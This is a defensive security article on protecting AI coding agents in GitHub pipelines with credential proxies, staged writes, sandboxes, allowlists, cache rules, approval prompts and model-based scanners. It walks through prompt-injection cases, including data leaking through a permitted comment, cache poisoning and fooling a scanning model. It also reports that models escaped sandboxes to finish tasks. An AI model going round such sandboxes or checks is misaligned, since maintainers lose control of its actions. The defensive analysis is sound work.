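A credential proxy solves most of this problem. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and processes, and sends its model requests to the proxy, a small program outside the container. The proxy adds the API key and forwards each request to the provider. The agent gets the model's answer without holding the key, so it cannot print the key in a comment or send it to another server.

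A hijacked agent can still use the proxy. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, part of the documentation for Agentic Workflows, warns against treating its proxy as a separate check on who is calling, because any code running in the agent's container can send requests through it. An attacker could therefore spend the project's money on model calls until the job ends.

GitHub limits the cost with default caps of 1,000 AI credits, or $10, for each run and 5,000 credits for each workflow over 24 hours. Once a workflow exceeds the daily limit, GitHub skips the agent. But five runs at the maximum would use up the day's budget, so a persistent stranger might be able to stop the project's triage until the next day.

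Workflows can also avoid a stored key by using GitHub's own models. Organisations with a suitable Copilot plan can pay for model requests through the repository token if the workflow has the `copilot-requests: write` permission. The token expires when the job ends.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines most of these measures in one system. GitHub released a technical preview in February (GitHub, 2026) and a public preview in June (GitHub, 2026). The system became generally available to every repository on github.com on 28 October (Rojas, 2026). GitHub has not published adoption figures since then.

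GitHub assumes that a hijacked agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse permitted ones. It divides the defences into three layers.

The **substrate** layer consists of the runner's virtual machine and a few trusted containers. It keeps the components apart even if an attacker runs arbitrary code in the agent's container, provided the kernel, the container software and the trusted containers have no exploitable flaws.

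The **configuration** layer determines which components exist, how they connect and which container receives which credential. It cannot control how a component uses a connection once the run has started. A maintainer's mistake in the configuration can also give the agent a credential it should not have.

The **planning** layer divides the run into stages and specifies what may pass between them. Staged writes belong to this layer. It can limit a hijacked component's effects to its own stage and the output it passes on, but it cannot fix failed isolation or a badly assigned permission.

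A run goes through these layers as follows.

1. A maintainer writes the agent's instructions in ordinary English, in a Markdown file. A header lists the events that start the workflow, its permissions, the network addresses it may contact and the kinds of change it may propose.
2. GitHub's compiler checks the header and turns the file into a standard Actions workflow. In strict mode it rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcard network addresses.
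3. When an event arrives, an early job checks the role of the person who caused it. Another step cleans the event's text by disabling mentions of other users, for example, and removing links to unlisted sites. An instruction in plain English passes through this cleaning intact.
4. The agent starts in its own container with read-only access to the repository. It can reach the internet only through a firewall with a network allowlist, and the model only through the key proxy.
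5. To read issues or pull requests, the agent calls a tool gateway in another container. The gateway starts the tool servers and holds their credentials.
6. To change anything on GitHub, the agent submits a proposal to a separate server, which records it in a file. GitHub calls these proposals "safe outputs".
7. After the agent stops, a different job scans the file. If the scan finds no threat, further jobs with narrow write permissions check the proposals and apply them.

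The agent still needs compilers and other development tools, and installing copies in its container would be slow. GitHub instead gives it read-only access to much of the runner's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. The firewall, proxy and gateway also keep logs, so maintainers can reconstruct what the agent tried to do.

These protections apply to the standard path. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they do not cover write permissions that maintainers grant directly or custom jobs they add. GitHub's project page likewise recommends reviewing custom steps and integrations separately. A team using Agentic Workflows can therefore still pass the agent's output to a custom script that does not check it.

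### Checks on the type, number and content of writes

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out the rules for staged writes. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools. The specification's current version, 1.29.8, dates from 1 October 2026 and is still a working draft, although it describes a system already in use.

The agent can propose only the types of change that the maintainers have declared. If they have declared only comments, the agent has no tool for opening a pull request. Each proposal must also follow a fixed format, such as a title and a body for a new issue. The job that applies the proposal should have only the permission needed for that type of change, so a job that creates issues can't also edit pull requests.

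The maintainers set a maximum number for each type. If the agent is allowed three new issues and proposes four, the processor rejects the whole batch. This stops a hijacked agent from flooding the project in a single run, but an attacker who can start many runs gets the full allowance each time.

Content checks remove dangerous patterns from the text and redact links to sites outside the permitted list. The processor then checks where the change will go. By default, it refuses any proposal for another repository, and maintainers who want to allow another repository must list its exact name. The agent also cannot choose which issue it changes unless the maintainers allow it, because the issue number comes from the event that started the run. The processor must complete all these steps before it calls GitHub's API, and an invalid proposal must have no effect.

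Much of this protection comes from restricting what the agent can propose. A label proposal has no field for a shell command, and a workflow that declares only comments gives the agent no way to propose a merge. Free text is much harder to check. According to the specification, the agent may still write plausible but inappropriate content within the limits, and scanning for unknown credential formats is only moderately effective.

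Code changes make it harder to separate the agent from the jobs with write access. The agent can edit the working folder, and the specification describes a server that later commits and pushes from that folder, using a GitHub token the agent does not hold. Files the agent has written might cause the server to misidentify the repository it is handling. GitHub's defences include a list of expected folders, fixed before the agent starts, and a check of the destination before any push. Separation is easier for labels and comments, because the agent only needs to pass a short structured record to the job with write access.

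### A second model scans the proposals

The scan in step 7 is a different kind of defence because it relies on another model's judgement. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the scanning model reads the original instructions, the proposed outputs and any code changes. It then flags, with a separate yes or no for each, any signs of prompt injection, a leaked secret or a malicious code change. In the original design, a single yes blocked every write, as did a failure of the scan. GitHub now lets maintainers choose between blocking and review when the scan finds a threat.

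The scanning job cannot write to the repository, so an attacker who misleads the scanner gains only a false pass. This could happen because the scanner reads text the attacker may have influenced. By default, it also uses the same AI engine as the misled agent, so the two may share weaknesses. Maintainers can add conventional security scanners or choose another engine. They can also turn the scan off.

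Fixed rules can reject a fourth pull request or an unlisted label, but they cannot recognise a subtle flaw in an otherwise ordinary patch. The scan is most useful for such flaws because a model can sometimes detect them. It can also miss them, so a project should not give the agent broader permissions just because its output will be scanned.

### The labelling workflow, rebuilt

Maintainers can apply the same principles to the labelling workflow with ordinary Actions jobs. The first job, `get-labels`, has a read-only token, no checkout and no stored secrets that the agent can read. A proxy adds the OpenAI key outside the agent's container. The agent reads the issue and proposes one label.

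The second job starts after the agent has stopped. Its script, written here in outline, treats the agent's message as data:

```
allowed = ["bug", "crash", "documentation", "question",
           "feature", "performance", "installation", "other"]

proposal = parse_json(agent_message)

if proposal is a single string and proposal in allowed:
    add_label(event.issue_number, proposal)
else:
    stop
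```

The list leaves out every label that another workflow treats as approval, and the issue number comes from GitHub's event. If the script is correct and the runner's isolation holds, an attacker who completely controls the agent has only these options.

| Attacker's goal | Still possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a publishing key | No | Neither job holds one |
| Steal the OpenAI key | No | The key stays in the proxy |
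| Change code or merge a pull request | No | Neither token can write to the code |
| Relabel a different issue | No | The event supplies the issue number |
| Mark something as approved | No | No approval label is on the list |
| Give the new issue a wrong label | Yes | The script cannot tell which label is correct |
| Run up model costs | Yes, up to any cap | The agent can call the model through the proxy |

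This is a large improvement for little work. The attacker can now at most misfile their own issue and waste some money.

The second job's token can do more than its script does. GitHub has no permission for labels alone, so `issues: write` also allows the job to edit and close issues and to post comments. Only the script keeps the job from doing these things. The script should therefore stay short, and the job should not install packages or run code from a pull request.

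This arrangement is less helpful for an agent that repairs code, because it is impossible to list every acceptable patch in advance. With staged writes, the agent's patch can become a pull request instead of a direct change to the main branch, but a person or another system still has to review it.

### How a read-only agent can leak

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing what it reads, but it does not keep that material private. Anything the agent can read may appear in any text it is allowed to publish.

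Suppose a company gives an agent a credential that can read all its repositories, so it can answer questions about how the company's products fit together. The agent is allowed to post one comment on the public issue that triggered it. An attacker plants a request in the issue for details of an unreleased product, and the agent includes a summary from a private repository in its comment. The comment passes every fixed check because it has a permitted type, stays within the limit, goes to the right issue and contains no link or key.

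This is the trifecta, with data leaving through an ordinary comment. A firewall cannot stop this, because the agent never contacts an unlisted address and a later, trusted job posts the comment. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes a similar demonstration, GitLost, which Noma Security disclosed in July 2026.

Restricting the agent's output slows a leak but may not stop it. A comment can carry an entire document, while a choice of eight labels carries only three bits per issue, so an attacker would need at least 43 issues to extract a 128-bit key. Maintainers would probably notice the strange labels before then, but keeping the key out of the agent's reach is better than relying on them to notice.

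In a public repository, the danger comes mainly from credentials with broader access than the repository token. Maintainers usually add these so that an agent can work across several projects. The safest response is to remove that access. If the agent needs it, maintainers have to control who can influence the agent or where its output can go.

### GitHub's rules on author role and visibility

In *Under the hood*, GitHub promised to add two kinds of controls "in the coming months", one based on the role of an item's author and the other on whether a repository is public or private. GitHub has since shipped both.

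The rules on author role, which make up the integrity filter, came first. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for 18 March, version 0.60.0 introduced the default minimum of "approved" for public repositories. Two days later, version 0.62.2 replaced an older on-or-off setting with the adjustable integrity levels, according to the *Weekly Update* (2026) for 23 March.

The tool gateway applies the filter to the results of the agent's GitHub calls. GitHub counts content from a repository's owners, members and collaborators as "approved", along with a few other categories, such as pull requests that do not come from forks. Content from people with a weaker connection to the project, such as first-time contributors, is "unapproved", and content from strangers is "none". A maintainer can raise an item to "approved" with a designated label or exclude it with another.

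The filter's default setting would protect the company in the example from a stranger's issue. But the labelling workflow has to sort such issues, so it would need the lowest setting, "none". GitHub recommends that setting only if something reviews the output before the workflow applies it. Checking against the script's fixed list is a reasonable review for labels, though it would not be for comments or code. At that setting the filter gives this workflow almost no protection against a new attacker, so the workflow has to rely on the limits on credentials and writes.

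The filter also rates an item by its author, even when the text came from someone else. By default, GitHub applies no minimum to private repositories and counts everything in them as approved. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, any instructions in the email are trusted as if the employee had written them.

The October specification's visibility rules prohibit a private workflow from sending data to public destinations by default, including public repositories and public logs. Maintainers can turn this protection off entirely or for particular tool servers. If they do, the workflow will not compile in strict mode. Outside strict mode, the compiler only issues a warning.

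The specification states this default for private workflows. For a public workflow with a broad credential, maintainers should also check `allowed-repos`, which determines the repositories the agent may read. By default, the agent may read every repository the token can reach. GitHub Next describes a "public" option that excludes private repositories, and maintainers can also name a single repository. The setting can only narrow what the token already permits, so it is a useful second limit, but a token that cannot read the private repositories is safer.

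## Confining the runner: files, processes, network and shared storage

The rebuilt labelling workflow keeps the publishing key off the agent's runner, so nobody can steal it from there. The OpenAI key is on the runner, inside the proxy, and is safe only if the agent cannot escape its container and read it. When anything valuable has to share a machine with the agent, the agent needs a sandbox, a set of enforced limits on what a program can reach.

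A labelling agent needs very little from its machine, so maintainers can confine it tightly. An agent that repairs code is harder to confine because it needs a shell, a writable copy of the project and usually access to a package registry, and it may have to run tests that a stranger wrote.

### Files

GitHub discards a hosted runner's virtual machine after each job, so a file the agent changes cannot affect a later run unless the workflow saves it somewhere else. But within a job, every step uses the same disk.

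A container can limit the agent's access to the runner's disk. The software that starts the container controls which of the runner's folders are mounted (made visible inside it) and whether the agent can write to each one. For example, a read-only mount stops the agent from replacing a compiler. But the agent can still read every file in the folder, including any credentials, so a folder that holds secrets should not be mounted.

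Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox that confines commands without a full container. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a tool that relies on namespaces, a kernel feature that containers also use. A namespace gives a process its own view of one resource, such as the file system, the list of running processes or the network. Anthropic's October 2025 engineering post *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox that lets commands read and write in the working folder and blocks changes to files outside it. The limits also cover any scripts and programs that a command starts. Blocking changes to files does not stop commands from reading them, so maintainers should separately deny access to credential files elsewhere on the disk.

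A sandbox cannot protect the working folder from an agent whose job is to edit it, and the danger arises when something else uses the folder afterwards.

### Hiding a secret and removing it

Credentials also sit in the memory of running programs. A program normally passes its environment variables to every program it starts, so a key in the harness's environment reaches the agent's shell unless the harness removes it. Even then, the key remains in the harness's own memory, where another process may be able to read it and a process with administrator rights almost certainly can.

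On GitHub's Linux runners, any step can become administrator with the `sudo` command, without a password. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the action's default `drop-sudo` setting removes that power before Codex starts, and nothing later in the job can restore it. Maintainers can instead run Codex under a separate account with few rights. OpenAI warns against relying on the action's `read-only` option to protect secrets, because Codex still runs with elevated privileges in that mode, even though it can't change files or use the network.

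In March 2025, attackers altered `tj-actions/changed-files`, a packaged action that more than 23,000 repositories used. The altered version used administrator rights to read secrets from the memory of the runner's software, then wrote them to the workflow logs. The attack didn't involve an agent, but a hijacked agent with the same rights could read the same memory.

Clearing environment variables, dropping `sudo` and switching accounts all hide a secret that is still on the machine. They work only while the kernel has no exploitable flaw and no program with higher privileges will act for the agent. Container management software is one such program. It usually accepts commands through a Unix socket, a connection point for programs on the same machine, and an agent that can reach this socket effectively has administrator rights. Claude Code can block Unix sockets on Linux, but only with a filter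 that Anthropic makes optional to install.

Removing a secret means that no step in the job ever receives it, so a flaw in the sandbox exposes nothing.

If a secret has to stay on the machine, the type of isolation matters. Ordinary containers share the runner's kernel, so a single kernel flaw may let the agent escape. Google's gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's requests before they can reach the real one. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic uses gVisor for code execution on claude.ai. A separate virtual machine would also give the agent its own kernel, but it would start more slowly and need more setup.

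### Network allowlists

A network allowlist requires the job's traffic to pass through a checkpoint. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, commands have no direct internet connection. They can reach only a proxy outside the sandbox, which forwards a request only if the allowlist permits it.

The labelling agent already has the issue's text in its prompt, so its maintainers can block every address except the model proxy. A coding agent usually has to download packages, and data could leave through any site on its allowlist if outsiders can upload to that site or read what it records. Narrower allowlist entries reduce this risk. In the firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which handles delegated coding tasks, allowing a domain also allows all its subdomains, while allowing a full URL allows only that path and those below it.

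That firewall is on by default. According to GitHub, it always allows the GitHub hosts that Copilot needs, and a recommended list also allows common package and container registries. When it blocks a request, Copilot posts the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it in the pull request, which might be a maintainer's first sign of an injection.

GitHub acknowledges that the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, so MCP servers and the setup steps that maintainers configure can still contact any address. It also warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall. Since April, organisations have been able to impose one policy on all their repositories, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). By default, the setting is still controlled separately for each repository, and a repository's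 administrator can switch the firewall off.

The Copilot firewall does not protect other agents on hosted runners. In March, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that these runners allow unrestricted outbound access and announced a firewall for them. It would run outside the virtual machine, so even an attacker with administrator rights inside the machine could not change its rules. Organisations could list permitted domains and permitted HTTP methods, the part of a request that distinguishes fetching a page from sending data. They could record traffic to see what their workflows need before blocking the rest.

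GitHub planned a public preview within six to nine months, or by late December. So far it has delivered only a technical preview that logs outbound traffic, which it described in a July progress report that left blocking to future work. By early December, it had announced no version that blocks traffic.

Projects that want to block traffic now have other choices, including the firewall built into GitHub Agentic Workflows. Companies can connect hosted runners to their own Azure network, and GitHub says the network's firewall rules then apply to the runners. StepSecurity sells Harden-Runner, a monitoring tool that can also block connections. In July, Kurmi (2026) announced that blocking now works on macOS and Windows runners too. GitHub also has a package firewall, which entered public preview in October for Enterprise Cloud customers. GitHub (2026) says it inspects package downloads for signs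 of malicious activity. It screens only the requests that administrators route through it, so it can't stop an agent from sending a key to some other site.

Projects that host their own runners also have to consider addresses inside the company network. Microsoft's *Designing GitHub Actions Runners on Private AKS* points out that a runner with access to private systems becomes part of the security boundary. A hijacked agent on such a runner could reach internal services that outsiders can't, even if the allowlist blocks the entire public internet.

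### How data can leave through GitHub itself

A job that works on a GitHub project usually has to contact GitHub, so GitHub is on the allowlist. The attacker can read any public comment, branch or log there, so a stolen secret written to one of them can leak without the job contacting an unlisted address, as the product details did in the earlier example.

Rules about HTTP methods help a little, since they could block sending for an agent that only needs to read. They cannot help if the agent's task is to post comments or push code. Copilot cloud agent can push only to branches whose names start with `copilot/`, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. This protects the main branch from unwanted changes, but in a public repository anyone can read the new branch.

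Secrets can also leak through workflow logs. The agent needs no permission to write to these logs because the runner records whatever a command prints. The `tj-actions` attack leaked secrets this way, and in public repositories anyone could read them. StepSecurity discovered the attack when its monitoring recorded a connection to a GitHub-operated address that the affected workflows did not normally contact. An allowlist could have stopped the attack before it reached the secrets, but only if the list did not allow every GitHub address.

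In November, GitHub (2026) began scanning workflow logs for secrets in a public preview. The scan runs after the workflow finishes and looks for known formats of particular providers' keys. It can prompt a maintainer to revoke a leaked key, but an attacker watching the repository may copy the key first.

Many stolen secrets leave through ordinary outbound calls. Kurmi cites the Megalodon campaign, which took secrets from 5,500 public repositories, and GhostAction, which stole more than 3,000 secrets through malicious workflows. StepSecurity has an interest in such figures because it sells the tool that blocks these calls. The cases still support using an allowlist, because blocking the easiest route out forces an attacker to use one that the project can monitor.

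### Shared folders, artifacts and caches

An agent that can edit the project can rewrite its build script, and a later step in the same job may then run that script with a secret in its environment. The agent should therefore be the last step in its job. Any job with more authority should start from a fresh copy of the project and accept only the patch or label that the agent proposed.

Artifacts, files that one job uploads for another to download, can undo this precaution. If a release job downloads a finished program from the agent's job, it will publish any changes the agent made to that program. Comparing checksums doesn't help, because a matching checksum only proves that the file hasn't changed since the agent's job uploaded it. The release job should build the program itself from reviewed code.

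Caches are riskier because maintainers may not realize that they connect two jobs. A workflow can save downloaded packages and build results so later runs don't have to fetch or build them again. According to GitHub's *Cache action*, GitHub separates caches by key, version and branch, but makes the default branch's cache available to other branches.

A shared cache can let an attacker steal a key even when each job's permissions are correct. For example, the agent's job might have a read-only token and no secrets, while a separate release job holds the publishing key, and both jobs use the default branch's cache. If a hijacked agent gets an altered build tool into the cache, the release job will later restore the tool and run it with access to the publishing key. A shared cache also played a part in the compromise of the coding agent Cline, discussed later among the case reports.

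Until June, GitHub let every workflow write to its cache, including those that a stranger could start. As GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) sets out, a job now gets read-only access when two conditions hold:

- someone other than a collaborator on the repository can cause the event that started it;
- the job runs in the context of the default branch and uses that branch's cache.

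This covers `pull_request_target` and issue comments, among other events. Runs triggered by `pull_request` can still write, but only to a separate cache that workflows on the default branch don't restore.

The change closes the most direct route, but GitHub bases cache access on who can start the job, whereas prompt injection depends on what the agent reads. A triage agent scheduled to run every night may read issues from forty strangers, and GitHub still gives scheduled jobs write access to the default branch's cache. Maintainers can close this gap with `cache-mode`, a setting GitHub has since added to limit cache access for a workflow or a single job. Having the release job restore no cache is safer still, and the only drawback is a slower build.

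### Defaults in four products

Vendors' sandboxes enforce different boundaries by default, partly because some were designed for a developer's own computer and others for a runner.

| Product | Files and privileges | Network | Watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex action | Removes `sudo`; Codex usually confines commands to the workspace | Off | Windows jobs have to run without the `sudo` protection |
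| Claude Code sandbox | Commands can change files only in the working folder | Closed, with a proxy for permitted sites | On Linux it needs two extra packages |
| Gemini CLI | Depends on the sandbox method | Depends on the method and its settings | Gemini CLI never selects gVisor automatically |
| Copilot cloud agent | Temporary Actions environment | Allowlist with GitHub and common registries | The firewall covers only the agent's shell processes |

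Codex has the strictest defaults for unattended work. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes network access as off by default, and the Codex action adds its own limit on privileges. On a developer's computer, Codex can ask for approval when a command needs the network, but in an unattended pipeline, maintainers have to decide on exceptions in advance or let such commands fail.

Anthropic built Claude Code's sandbox partly to reduce permission prompts, and found that it cut them by 84 per cent in internal use. That is a good reason for developers to turn it on, but the figure doesn't measure how well the sandbox stops attacks. On a Linux runner, the sandbox needs bubblewrap and socat, which carries network traffic to the proxy. A workflow should check for both and stop if either is missing. GitHub released a comparable sandbox for Copilot in October, but presents it as protection for developers'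 own machines (GitHub, 2026).

Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes several sandboxing methods and calls gVisor the strongest, but users have to install it and select it by name. gVisor mainly protects the host machine from the agent, so a project still needs a separate rule about which sites the agent may contact.

Gemini CLI version 0.39.1 also fixed two weaknesses in unattended runs, according to a Google advisory republished by the security company Miggo. One was in how the harness decided which project folders to trust, and the other was in how it enforced the list of permitted tools. Google's action installs the latest version by default, so only maintainers who pinned their workflow to an older version need to act.

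Advisories like this are useful evidence because they record a limit that failed in practice. Vendor documentation is reliable about what a sandbox should block, but has less information about how often it succeeds. Logs can provide some of that information for a single project. For instance, according to OpenAI, Codex can export a record of each connection that its network proxy allowed or refused. A refused connection shows that the limit worked on that occasion, but the log cannot show data that left by a route that bypassed the proxy.

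Sandboxes can also fail without an attacker. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task. The company argues that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, so a sandbox that held an older model may need retesting when a project upgrades to a newer one.

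## Confirmation: who approves what, and whether approval works

Permissions and sandboxes leave some decisions open, such as whether a stranger's pull request should start the agent and whether the agent's patch is good enough to merge. Maintainers can make these decisions themselves. Nobody watches the agent in an unattended pipeline, so maintainers usually have to decide before the run starts or after it ends.

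### Approving outsiders' runs

GitHub (2021) began holding workflow runs on pull requests from first-time contributors until someone with write access to the repository approves them. Owners can now choose from three versions of this rule. The weakest applies only to first-time contributors who are also new to GitHub. The default applies to anyone who has never had a change merged into the repository, and the strictest to everyone outside the project.

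GitHub designed these rules mainly to stop outsiders from wasting computing time, and the rules leave large gaps for workflows that run agents. They never apply to `pull_request_target`, the trigger that projects are tempted to use when an agent needs a key. They also cover only pull requests, so a new issue starts its workflow without anyone's approval. Under the default rule, an attacker no longer needs approval after getting one typo fix merged.

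A maintainer who does get to decide may look in the wrong place. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises inspecting the changed files, especially any changes to workflow files. That works against a malicious script, but an injection could be in the pull request's description or in a new paragraph of AGENTS.md. It could even be in text that the agent reads but the web page doesn't display. The surveys of public repositories discussed later look for this kind of text.

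Approval can also cover changes the maintainer hasn't checked. Forgejo, an alternative to GitHub that organisations can host themselves, offers two buttons. "Approve once" starts the pending runs, and a new commit needs another approval. "Approve always" also approves every later run from the same author, who can then add planted text without needing another approval.

In July, GitHub (2026) started holding public-repository workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious until a collaborator approves them in a logged-in web session. GitHub introduced this to stop attackers who use stolen credentials to push malicious workflow files, so an ordinary issue containing a planted instruction would probably not trigger it.

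### Author filters

An author filter replaces case-by-case approval with a rule, such as requiring write access to the repository. This takes no one's time and works at any hour. It suits agents that maintainers start with a comment, because strangers don't need to start them, but it doesn't suit the labelling workflow, which exists to sort strangers' issues.

Another weakness of author filters, shared with GitHub's cache rule, is that they check who started the run, not whose text the agent reads. If a maintainer asks the agent to investigate a stranger's issue, the run passes the filter because the maintainer is trusted, and the stranger's text enters the prompt. GitHub's integrity filter prevents this, but only by hiding the issue from the agent. The tests on live pipelines discussed later measure how much author filters help.

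### When nobody can answer a prompt

While the agent runs in a pipeline, the harness has to rely on rules the maintainers set in advance. The simplest is a fixed list of permitted tools. For example, the harness might let a reviewing agent read files and write one comment, and block everything else.

Such a list restricts no more than its broadest entry does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is practically the same because a Python program can start any other program. These developers were working on their own machines, but a maintainer could easily put the same entry in a workflow file.

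Even a narrow list of permitted tools doesn't control how the agent uses them. If the list permits comments, the agent can post one containing private data. A person or a model has to judge the content, and a person can do so only after the agent has stopped.

### Review after the run

Staged writes give maintainers a fixed comment or patch to review, because the agent has finished and nothing else it reads can change the proposal. A reviewer can reject a bad proposal but cannot recover a leaked key or money the agent has already spent on model calls.

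If the proposal is a code change, someone usually reviews it when deciding whether to merge the pull request. The agent should not be able to approve its own work. A GitHub setting, off by default in new organisations, controls whether workflows can use the repository token to create or approve pull requests. Turning it on so that staged writes can open pull requests also lets workflows approve them, so a project that does this should not give the agent's job write permission for pull requests.

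Approval before release is the last chance to stop a bad change. Maintainers can store a publishing key in a protected environment, a named group of settings and secrets that a job must request. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that the job gets the environment's secrets only after a reviewer approves it. Maintainers can name up to six people or teams as reviewers, only one of which needs to approve, and can bar whoever started the job from approving it. Administrators can bypass these rules by default, so a project that wants to require approval for everyone should turn that exception off.

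This step is good at preventing an unexpected release, because someone has to agree that a release should happen now. It is weaker against sabotage that has already passed merge review, because the reviewer can approve the job without necessarily checking the code it will publish.

### What a person needs in order to decide

The survey *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an approval process shared by several major agent platforms, in which agents must pause before consequential actions, show a person structured information, and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. But a person can make an explicit decision without understanding it. To be useful, a confirmation should show the exact action with its arguments, make the consequence clear, and come rarely enough that the person still pays attention.

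A confirmation prompt that shows a command does not always show its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever that script contains.

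A pipeline's reviewers face a similar problem when they read the agent's summary of its own patch, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls the summary. Reviewers need to see the changed lines, the literal text of any comment, and the task the agent was given. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people judge a request partly by whether it fits the task, and they recommend that tools distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, an agent asked to fix a spelling mistake may have permission to change the release script, but a reviewer who knows the task has reason to question that change.

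Frequent prompts tire people. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Many developers would rather answer fewer questions. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which reviewers tire, and finds that safety is highest when the agent asks about only some actions. This result depends on the model's assumptions about fatigue and was not tested on people.

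However, fewer prompts do not guarantee more careful answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of the overreaching ones. Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts to about 11. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions it was asked about.

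The comparison is imperfect, partly because the second group saw a prompt only where their own rules called for one. The sessions also lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show much about long-term fatigue. Still, the result suggests that asking less often may not be enough to fix a project's approval step.

### How often people notice something harmful

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97 per cent. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented but only 3 per cent of individual requests, and this difference is more informative. People may think harder about a plan, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

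Anthropic ran a controlled experiment to test whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published this result to justify replacing those prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may also have been careless because they worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would not damage anything of their own. But carelessness of that kind is a poor explanation for the drop within sessions, which also fits what people say about themselves in surveys.

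Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied people working with an agent that an attacker had already compromised. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine tasks and later said whether anything had seemed unusual. The researchers counted "unsure" as noticing. The rate of noticing was 8.6 per cent among participants who saw one general warning at the start, 20 per cent with a reminder beside every answer, and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious.

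One task closely resembled an attack on automated code review. A planted comment distorted the agent's assessment of a job candidate's code, and 9.1 per cent of the IT professionals noticed, compared with 13.5 per cent of other participants. In another task, the agent recommended a malicious package, and none of the professionals noticed. The groups were small, so professionals may not be worse at noticing attacks, but these results give no sign that technical knowledge is enough protection.

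In merge review, the reviewer examines finished code instead of answering prompts. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers agent-written code that passed the automatic checks but sometimes contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

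The participants did better after seeing the results of their first solutions, fixing 51 per cent of the defects in the second round compared with 28 per cent in the first. They also spent almost twice as long on the cases they got right. The defects were ordinary mistakes, and an attacker could hide one more carefully. But the participants were working on small exercises and may have had less reason to be thorough than a maintainer whose users depend on the code.

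Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not always review its other actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action, such as internet access or a change to the deployment settings, without close review. The rate among the other respondents was 67 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers controlled for how much each developer used agents.

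None of these studies observed maintainers reviewing the output of an unattended workflow. Most of the evidence on fatigue comes from people interrupted by a prompt during their own work. A maintainer can review a staged write at a convenient time and take longer over it, so Anthropic's 13.6 per cent detection rate may be too low for that setting. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues is closer to that setting, and its detection rate is higher but still below half.

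Volume is a problem in both settings. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that pull requests written partly by AI are merged faster, and with fewer recorded reviews, than those written only by people. Faster merging doesn't suggest that maintainers give agents' work extra scrutiny, though it could mean that the changes are simpler.

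### Letting a model approve

A model can judge every tool call while the agent runs, without getting tired. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic lets some actions proceed without review, including reading files and editing them inside the project folder. A second language model, called the classifier, judges the rest, such as shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reasons at greater length before making a final decision.

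As with GitHub's scan of staged writes, the second model may fall for the same planted text as the first. To keep that text away from the classifier, Anthropic's harness removes the results of earlier tool calls and the agent's own explanations, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If a file tells the agent to send a key to an outside address, the classifier never reads the file, but it can see that the agent is trying to send a key and that the user did not ask for this.

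This protection depends on how the issue text reaches the agent. In the labelling workflow, the title and body of the stranger's issue are part of the prompt. If the harness treated that whole prompt as the user's message, the classifier would treat the stranger's words as the maintainers' own. Maintainers could avoid this by putting only the issue number in the prompt and having the agent fetch the text with a tool.

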